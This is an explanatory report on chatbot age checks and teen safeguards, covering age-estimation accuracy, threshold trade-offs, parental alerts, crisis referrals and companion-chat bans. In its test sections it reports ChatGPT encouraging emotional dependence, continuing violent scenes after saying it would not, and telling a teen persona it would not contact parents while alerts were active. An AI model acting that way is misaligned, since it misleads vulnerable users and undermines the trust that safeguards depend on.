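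Adults can appeal through their account settings by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, so adults can also use verification to stop having their behaviour analysed. Verification is not available for every account.

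Mistaking a teenager for an adult is harder to correct than the reverse. If OpenAI wrongly decides that a teenager has turned 18, a parent with a linked account may get a notice that the protections will soon end. But according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager, not the parent, can verify the teenager's age. A 15-year-old who prefers the adult version has no reason to do so. OpenAI could fix this by letting a linked parent keep the protections until the teenager completes an age check.

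### Character.AI, Meta and Google

The other large companies also combine several methods. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025, it said it would use its own age model together with outside tools, including Persona's. Meta looks for teenagers who registered on Instagram with an adult's date of birth. In January 2026, it said it would also use age prediction to keep suspected teenagers from using its AI characters.

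Google's best-known system is on YouTube, which began estimating American users' ages in 2025 from signals such as the videos they search for and watch. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie, an identity document or a credit card. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* compares OpenAI's and Google's methods. But viewing habits and conversations are different evidence, so even accurate estimates on YouTube wouldn't show how well Google can identify minors who use Gemini.

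None of these three companies appears to have published an error rate for its own age predictions.

### How accurate are the checks?

Facial age estimation has the best public test results, because NIST runs every company's software on the same photographs. Its collection has about 11 million, from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, Cognitec's software misjudged the ages of people aged 18 to 24 by an average of 2.4 to 3.1 years, depending on the set of photos. The weakest program among those with comparable results was off by an average of 7.5 years on arrest photos.

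An average error of 2.5 years is large when the task is to separate a 16-year-old from an 18-year-old. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, the software would judge about 26% of people who had just turned 16 to be 18 or older. A company can reduce this risk with a buffer, for instance by accepting a face as adult only if the estimate is at least 25. About 0.2% of the 16-year-olds would then pass, but about 94% of people who had just turned 20 would fail and need another way to prove their age.

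In NIST's May 2026 results for biometric age estimation, the lowest rate at which minors passed as 25 or older was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A newly submitted program from Entrust wrongly rejected 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men who were old enough, the lowest rate NIST had recorded for women and the second-lowest for men.

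No age-estimation program is best for everyone. Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy depends on sex, region of birth, age and image quality, and these factors affect each program differently. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings also change with the age threshold. In 2025, Yoti's software had the lowest average error for ages 13 to 16, but Idemia's did best on a measure of false positives, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. A chatbot company that wants to keep 15-year-olds out of an adult service should care more about false positives, because a program with a low average error can still make a few very large mistakes.

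A chatbot company may also get worse results than NIST did, because NIST used official photos and did not test make-up, disguises or other attempts to fool the software. The border photos are probably the closest to a selfie taken at home, since NIST (2026) describes them as webcam pictures that are often badly lit or taken at an awkward angle. Cognitec's average error was highest on those photos.

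Australia tested a wider range of methods in its Age Assurance Technology Trial, which the government commissioned before it barred under-16s from social media. The trial's final 2025 report concluded that age checks can be private and effective, but no single method suits every service. The trial examined products from specialist suppliers, so its results can't be applied to ChatGPT's age predictions.

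The only known error rate for chatbot age prediction comes from a leak. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million minors. Fewer may actually miss the protections for minors, because teenagers who give their real age get them whatever the model predicts. The figure dates from early 2026 or before, and OpenAI says it has kept improving the system. OpenAI's help page admits that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate.

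The leaked 12% figure covers only one kind of mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained of being stuck in teen mode, but complaints can't show what share of adults the system misclassifies. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 12% reflects a weak model or a decision to inconvenience fewer adults.

### Why the threshold is a policy decision

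An age classifier typically scores each account on how likely its user is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score above which it treats a user as a minor. For example, a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. At a moderate threshold, its classifier catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults, or 45,000 accounts. At a lower threshold, it catches 97% of minors but wrongly flags 15% of adults, or 135,000 accounts.

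| | Moderate setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 90,000 | 97,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| All accounts flagged | 135,000 | 232,000 |

Even at the moderate setting, a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. The stricter setting protects 7,000 more minors but flags 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each extra minor. It is the better choice only if missing a minor is at least 13 times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult, which is a value judgment that engineers can't settle by measuring error rates.

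How many wrongly flagged adults are acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged account. If an adult loses romantic role-play until they take a selfie, wrongly flagging 13 adults may be reasonable to keep one teenager away from sexual chat. If flagged users lose the whole service or have to send a passport, the burden on adults is much greater. A company can also use different thresholds for different restrictions. It could stop giving extreme diet plans to anyone who might be a minor, since adults lose little, and close an account only when it is nearly certain the user is a minor.

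A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many minors a classifier misses or how many adults it wrongly flags. The moderate setting classifies 94.5% of accounts correctly and the stricter one 86.2%. A classifier that never flagged anyone would score higher than the stricter setting, at 90%, because 90% of the accounts belong to adults, but it would protect no minors. Regulators who want to compare companies therefore need both error rates and the share of users who are minors. If only 1% of the accounts belonged to minors, the moderate setting would flag 58,500 accounts, and about 85% of them would belong to adults.

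Appeals fix some mistakes and create others. If 80% of the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults prove their age, 9,000 remain in the teen version. But if 5% of the 90,000 correctly flagged minors also pass the age check, perhaps by using an older brother's face, another 4,500 minors get the adult version. A company that reports only how well its classifier works would not count these minors.

A better classifier would miss fewer minors and wrongly flag fewer adults, but someone would still have to choose the threshold for treating a user as a minor. Companies now make that choice, and they have a commercial reason to avoid annoying paying adults. California's test, whether an operator has "reasonably determined" that a user isn't a minor, doesn't specify how many minors a company may miss. A regulator could set a maximum and let companies compete to meet it while wrongly flagging as few adults as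 possible.

### The dispute over privacy and exclusion

Many people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, so linking their account to a face or a passport worries them more than an age check at an off-licence would. Inferring age from data the company already holds spares most adults such a check, but someone who lets a company store their conversations to get better answers hasn't necessarily agreed to let it use those conversations to guess their age. OpenAI gives users an email address for objections.

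Ambrose argues that making chatbots collect more personal information is the wrong way to protect children. The signal she proposes for children's devices would reveal nothing about adults, but it would protect only children whose parents switch it on. A reasonable compromise is for companies to start with the device's signal and ask for more information only when the user's behaviour clearly contradicts it.

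Collecting identity documents to check age exposes users to data breaches. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside supplier that used them to review appeals about age. Deleting documents quickly limits how many a breach can expose. If 1,000 people a day send in a document, a service that deletes each one after seven days holds about 7,000 at any time, while one that keeps them all has 365,000 after a year. The classifier's threshold also affects the risk, because each adult wrongly flagged as a minor may have to send in a sensitive picture.

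Document checks also exclude people who have no suitable document, including many teenagers and some migrants and poor adults. Companies can accept more kinds of document, as Persona does with residence and work permits in some countries, or offer a selfie check instead. But facial age estimation is less accurate for some groups. A young-looking woman from a group whose ages the software often underestimates may fail the selfie check and have no document to use instead. She would then stay on the teen version of ChatGPT, and a service that bans minors would block her entirely.

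Cryptographic proofs would address much of the privacy objection, because the chatbot company would learn only the user's age bracket and would hold no documents that could leak. California's proposed rules allow them, according to Eichen and Leong. However, most of these credentials are based on an official record of age, so they do little for people who have no documents. Users also need a phone that can hold the credential and an issuer they trust.

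## What have companies changed for minors, and do the changes work?

Since August 2025, the largest chatbot companies have tightened their rules for teenagers, added parental controls and alerts, and stopped offering some products to minors. In independent tests, some of these safeguards worked as described and others often failed. No published study appears to show whether any of them has made children safer.

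### What would count as proof?

Researchers can most easily measure how a safeguard performs in tests, for example whether a chatbot gives fewer harmful replies to invented teenage users. Exposure, the number of harmful replies that real minors receive, is a more useful measure. The most important measure is harm, such as the number of minors who injure themselves or develop an eating disorder.

A safeguard can do well in tests and still leave many minors exposed. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of harmful replies on teenage accounts, but 12% of minors use accounts that the company treats as adult. If all minors ask similar questions, the filter reduces their overall exposure by about 70%. The reduction is smaller if the minors on adult accounts ask more dangerous questions, and some of them may have lied about their age to do so. Lower exposure might not reduce harm if teenagers get the same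 advice from another chatbot or a website.

Some data on real minors exist, but they describe how minors use chatbots, not how many harmful replies they receive.

| Safeguard | Results in tests | Data on real minors | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter replies for teenagers | Firm on sexual role-play, mixed on other subjects | None published | Not measured |
| Parental alerts | None on more than a dozen new accounts, four on two older ones | None published | Not measured |
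| Crisis referrals | Fewer hotlines named after August 2026 | OpenAI says it showed hotlines more often | Not measured |
| Break reminders | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts | Nearly half of users stopped or paused within five minutes | Not measured |
| End of open-ended chat | No published test | None published | Not measured |
| Adults-only rules | Weak age checks | 2% of Australian children had used an adults-only companion | Not measured |

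### Stricter replies for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) links the change to pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents. On 18 August 2026, the company announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, classifiers and settings rather than a separate app or model. The company applies it to ChatGPT accounts it believes belong to teenagers. OpenAI says these protections cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and explicit content. They apply by default, and teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content.

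Child-safety experts wanted evidence before they would recommend ChatGPT for Teens. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who runs the campaign group Fairplay, complains that OpenAI faces "no accountability mechanism" if the protections fail. He points out that the company's earlier limits on content about suicide, violence and drugs did not work or wore off. Torney and Radesky are more sympathetic in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, and consider a separate experience for minors the right approach in principle.

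The most detailed evidence comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the assessment that found fewer hotline referrals after the launch. ChatGPT refused all the prompts for romantic or sexual role-play and suggested something else, which is an important success given what testers had recorded on Character.AI. But it had refused the same prompts in July, so this success can't be credited to the new version.

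The testers also repeated 168 prompts, including questions about ChatGPT's feelings and the user's attachment to it, using accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most of the replies hardly changed after the launch. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT was now not supposed to imply that it has feelings or encourage emotional dependence. Yet when a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it still answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It rejected a tester who confessed to a crush, but responded to some less direct remarks as if it were the user's partner. It also continued violent scenes after saying that it wouldn't.

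ChatGPT did better when a persona was clearly ill. Clinical reviewers judged many of its crisis replies medically sound, and in some areas better than before the launch. For instance, ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old persona restrict her food or hide her behaviour from her mother. It recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a paediatrician.

This seems to contradict CCDH, which in October 2026 judged half of ChatGPT's first answers about eating disorders harmful. The two groups used different prompts and definitions of harm. CCDH asked each question in a new conversation, so ChatGPT had little sign that the user was ill, while the Institute's persona described her symptoms at length. ChatGPT may therefore respond well once a girl has revealed an eating disorder but badly to an early question that sounds like ordinary dieting. If so, OpenAI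 has improved ChatGPT's responses to the teenagers whose eating disorders are easiest to recognise.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its own tests of how its models treat users under 18 in difficult cases. These tests make it easier to compare one model with the next, but they can't replace outside tests, because the company chooses the cases and decides what counts as a pass.

Meta made its main change in about September 2025, shortly after Reuters revealed the company's rules on "romantic or sensual" chats and 44 attorneys general wrote to the industry. DRG News (2025) reports that Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers, and directing them to expert resources instead. Avoiding a whole subject is easier than judging each reply, but a teenager who finally mentions an eating disorder gets a referral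 and no conversation, and may not raise it again.

The evidence on Meta's approach is mixed. The audit by Steel and colleagues found that Meta AI's app resisted nearly all attempts to get harmful content, but Common Sense Media still rates Meta AI an unacceptable risk. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots. That case was about social media, and the families and states suing chatbot companies have not won a similar order so far.

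Google offers a version of Gemini with protections for teenagers, but Common Sense Media rates that version high risk. There is less evidence about what the protections change, because no published test seems to have compared Gemini before and after Google introduced them. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested several assistants, including Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. It found that they had become better at handling explicit statements about suicide and self-harm but still couldn't safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions.

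### How a parental alert works

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that Adam Raine's parents had sued the company the month before. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had written to OpenAI about children's safety that September, advised it on the controls.

A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if either one sends an invitation and the other accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory, voice and image generation. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then notifies the parent.

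OpenAI's announcement of its parental controls, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), describes how an alert reaches a parent. Software first looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm. A small team of trained people then reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company shares only what it thinks a parent needs to keep the child safe. It accepts that some alerts will be false alarms and considers that better than staying silent.

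OpenAI has since added two kinds of alert. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. This followed the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February, though OpenAI's announcement does not mention the shooting. The company announced alerts about eating disorders in August, but according to the Institute they did not start until 10 September. For three weeks, parents who read the August announcement could have believed the alerts were already working.

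Eating disorders are a good reason to involve parents. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the child's weight. She added that fewer than 20% of people with an eating disorder report ever having been treated for it. An alert could therefore reach families who don't know their child is ill. When Engadget asked which conversations would trigger an alert, OpenAI said only that it could send one if a conversation suggested "serious self-harm".

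Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour of the message. Golin doubts that OpenAI has hired enough people to review content thoroughly, and he wants figures on how many chats they check and how long they spend on each.

A rough calculation suggests that a small team can probably keep the one-hour promise only if few families use the feature. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* cites company data showing that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, of all ages, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If the same share applied to roughly 100 million users under 18, that would be 150,000 teenagers a week. At five minutes each, the reviews would take 12,500 hours, the work of more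 than 300 full-time employees. If only 5% of those teenagers had linked a parent's account, about 16 employees could handle the reviews. False alarms and night shifts would increase both staffing estimates.

Most families may well not use it. Golin says the overwhelming majority of parents don't use such tools, partly because companies make them hard to find. Engadget also cites a test of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 either did not work as described or were difficult to use. The test covered social media, so it only suggests that chatbot features might have similar problems. Alerts also don't help a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's, and OpenAI did not tell Engadget what it does when such a teenager has a dangerous conversation about eating.

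### Do the alerts arrive?

Early tests of the controls found delays. In November 2025, Common Sense Media used a linked teenage account to send ChatGPT messages that explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Robbie Torney, who leads the group's AI assessments, told Engadget that warnings took from 24 hours to more than 48 hours to arrive, and that sometimes none came. The Family Online Safety Institute tested the controls with a simulated teenage account the same month and also found weaknesses, including delays before settings took effect, according to TechRepublic.

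The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a larger test after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. It created more than a dozen accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who injured herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit statements about the danger. No parent account received an alert.

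Alerts arrived on two linked accounts that testers had used for weeks. Psychiatrists judged in advance which of the testers' prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Account | Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Alerts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch, age 13 | 541 | 2 | Three hours and three days |
| After the launch, age 13 | 251 | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the subject |

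Parents would not want 251 alerts, so the low number is not a failure in itself. OpenAI also seems to have become faster at sending them, although four alerts are too few to be sure. The bigger problem is that neither of the later alerts showed when the conversation had taken place, and OpenAI sent no more as the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A parent who got one alert in August would not have known that the danger continued into September.

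OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the alerts were active. It told the Institute that alerts become active about three hours after accounts are linked, and then added that figure to its help page. The Institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still got no alert.

Even a few such accounts would be strong evidence. If OpenAI caught 90% of explicit disclosures, it would have only a 1% chance of missing both of two properly linked accounts. But the Institute doesn't say how many there were, or make clear whether the three hours had passed before those conversations began. Publishing when each account was linked and when each conversation started would show whether they had.

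The Institute concludes that alerts depend on weeks of worrying messages rather than on how serious a single message is. That would be dangerous, because a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without a parent being alerted. But the accounts that produced alerts had more time to finish linking, so the delay OpenAI describes could also explain the pattern. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking a new account, using it for a week of ordinary homework and then making one explicit disclosure of a crisis.

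Faster alerts are possible. The Institute found that some mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. OpenAI would find it harder to respond that quickly, because these apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT and their makers expect such conversations. OpenAI's own target of an hour is a fair standard, and the company didn't meet it for any of the new accounts.

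### Crisis referrals

Besides alerting parents, a chatbot can tell the teenager directly where to find help. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to do this well before the Raines sued, but in October 2025 it admitted that ChatGPT failed to direct people to crisis resources 9% of the time, ABC7 News reports. That figure covers users of all ages.

The Institute's before-and-after test is more informative because it used the same 201 prompts each time. The overall fall in hotline referrals, from 33% to 23%, conceals very different changes by subject:

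| Subject of the prompt | Named a hotline before the launch | Named a hotline after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Hotlines nearly disappeared from replies about depression, and the drop is too large to be chance. OpenAI may have decided to keep hotlines for more urgent cases, but the psychiatrists chose these prompts because they thought a crisis resource was needed. Hotlines became more common in replies about substance use, which shows that OpenAI can change this behaviour when it wants to.

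Other results are less alarming. The share of replies that named any resource, whether a hotline, a professional or a general medical service, fell only from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. ChatGPT also told teenagers to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of replies, up from 87%. If teenagers ignore hotlines, as the adults in the earlier study of people in crisis did, referring them to a parent or teacher may be more useful. The evidence doesn't show which kind of referral helps teenagers more.

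The replies became about half as long, which helps a frightened reader, but other changes in style made them worse. They used harder words, and the reading level of matched replies rose from roughly that of a 13-year-old to that of a 15-year-old. Urgent language, such as telling the user to call emergency services immediately, also became less common.

Before the launch, almost every ChatGPT reply to a user in crisis included a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. OpenAI may have removed follow-up questions because critics say they keep teenagers talking, but a helpline nurse would have good reason to ask the same questions. ChatGPT still ended many of these replies by offering to continue the conversation. An hour into one exchange about disordered eating, it asked the tester to rate the app.

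OpenAI disputes the overall picture and told Axios that its own, larger dataset shows more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be correct, because the Institute repeated fixed prompts while OpenAI counted what real users saw. The number of hotlines shown can rise because more teenagers use ChatGPT or because ChatGPT refers people who don't need help. In the Institute's test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. To resolve the dispute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who saw a hotline before and after the launch.

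### Break reminders

OpenAI already reminded users to take breaks during long sessions, and on 16 July 2026 it announced more frequent reminders for teenagers. The announcement, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), presents them as a way to build balanced habits. Florida had sued the company six weeks earlier, alleging among other things that ChatGPT is addictive.

The Institute's testers saw only two reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions that they divided among several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than total time in the app, so a teenager who uses ChatGPT all evening in several chats may never get one.

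OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026, the same day as the Institute's assessment. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on a Reuters report, OpenAI's main evidence for the reminders is that nearly half of the teenagers who saw one paused or ended the conversation within five minutes.

This is one of the few published figures on how real teenagers respond to a safeguard, but it lacks a comparison with teenagers who saw no reminder. Many people who have been chatting for over an hour are about to stop anyway. If 40% would have stopped in those five minutes without a reminder, the reminder led only about one teenager in ten to stop. OpenAI could measure the effect by leaving out the reminder in a random share of long chats about harmless subjects.

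Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 100 million teenagers used it, 2% would be two million. Harmful replies are more likely in very long conversations, so this group deserves more attention than its size suggests.

### Ending companion chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chat for users under 18, which went further than any other large service had gone. By then the company faced several lawsuits by families and an FTC order, and ParentsTogether Action had published its test.

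Preventing minors from chatting is in principle the most effective safeguard against harmful replies, but it depends on how well the company identifies minors. Researchers could test this by opening some accounts with a child's age and others with an adult's age, then writing like a child on the adult accounts. No group appears to have published such a test of Character.AI.

The Institute tried the second kind of test on ChatGPT. Testers wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI replied that it needs several signals and up to two weeks to predict an age, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. A ban that relied on a similar system would let some minors keep using the chatbot for at least that long.

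Meta has also restricted its AI characters. In January 2026, when internal emails about companion chatbots became public in New Mexico's lawsuit, Meta said it would block users who say they are teenagers and users it suspects are. Teenagers lose access to the characters that invite romance but can still talk to Meta AI, which they use for schoolwork. The safety of those conversations depends on Meta AI's filters. There seems to be no independent test of the character restriction.

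Common Sense Media now wants OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from teenagers too, until independent tests show that its safeguards work. OpenAI compares this to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until they turned 18. This is an exaggeration, because the group proposes a pause, not a permanent ban. But OpenAI has the better argument on the main point, because ChatGPT's worst results concern a small share of conversations, and withdrawing it would also end all the ordinary ones. OpenAI could instead withdraw particular functions from teenagers, such as personal diet plans, until it can show that they are safe.

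### Adults-only rules

Some companies, such as Replika and Chai, officially admit only adults, which lets them offer adult content without building a version for teenagers.

A minimum age does little without a way to enforce it, as Italy's case against Replika showed. In eSafety's survey, 8% of children had used an AI companion. About a quarter of those users (2% of all children surveyed) had used one that was supposed to exclude them.

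A company can avoid the problem by withholding the riskiest content from everyone. Torney told Engadget that OpenAI had planned to offer erotic content to adults but did not release it. Press reports at the time said this was partly because its age estimates mistook too many teenagers for adults. Withholding the feature denies adults lawful content, but it also keeps sexual chat from a 15-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult.

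### Do bans move minors to less guarded services?

A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can find another companion chatbot within minutes, and some alternatives have weaker safeguards, as Chub AI's answers to eSafety showed. Critics of bans therefore worry that minors will move to more dangerous services.

Minors moving to another service can cancel out the benefit of a ban, depending on how many move and how much worse the other service is. If the other service produces harmful replies four times as often per hour, a ban reduces exposure only if less than a quarter of the lost hours move there. If the hours move to an assistant that refuses sexual role-play, or to time with friends, the ban does more good than its supporters claim.

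No study appears to have followed the minors who lost open-ended chat in November 2025. eSafety surveyed children a few months later, but it asked whether they had ever used each service, so the results can't show who switched. Many children had used adults-only companions, which shows that minors can reach them but not that they went there because of a ban.

Aura, the company whose monitoring software supplied the data for Maheux and colleagues, can see which AI apps a child uses, so it probably has the data for a better answer. Researchers could take children who used Character.AI before the ban and count the hours they spent on each app afterwards. The study would tend to underestimate displacement, because families who install monitoring software are not typical and their children may be less likely to move to an adult service.

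### Do alerts stop teenagers from asking for help?

Alerts could have a similar side effect. A teenager who knows that a parent may receive a warning might stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, unlink the accounts or use another chatbot. The concern is realistic because most of the young Americans who asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and some may have chosen a chatbot to keep it private.

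Alerting a parent is most dangerous when the parent is a cause of the teenager's distress. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that contacting him would put her in danger. OpenAI's announcement of the alerts describes no exception for such homes, whereas California's Adam's Law will let companies offer a crisis line instead of telling a parent.

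There appears to be no published evidence on how many teenagers the alerts deter. OpenAI could check whether teenagers send fewer messages about self-harm after linking their accounts, but a drop would be hard to interpret because they might feel better or might have learned to keep quiet. Golin suggests introducing alerts to a small group first to see whether the teenagers do better overall. Researchers would need to ask the teenagers themselves, including those who had unlinked their accounts.

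The effect also depends on whether teenagers know about the alerts. In the Institute's September 2026 tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old persona that it would not contact their parents, although the account was linked to a parent's and alerts were on. A teenager who believes that may speak more freely, but will have good reason not to trust the chatbot again if a parent then receives an alert.
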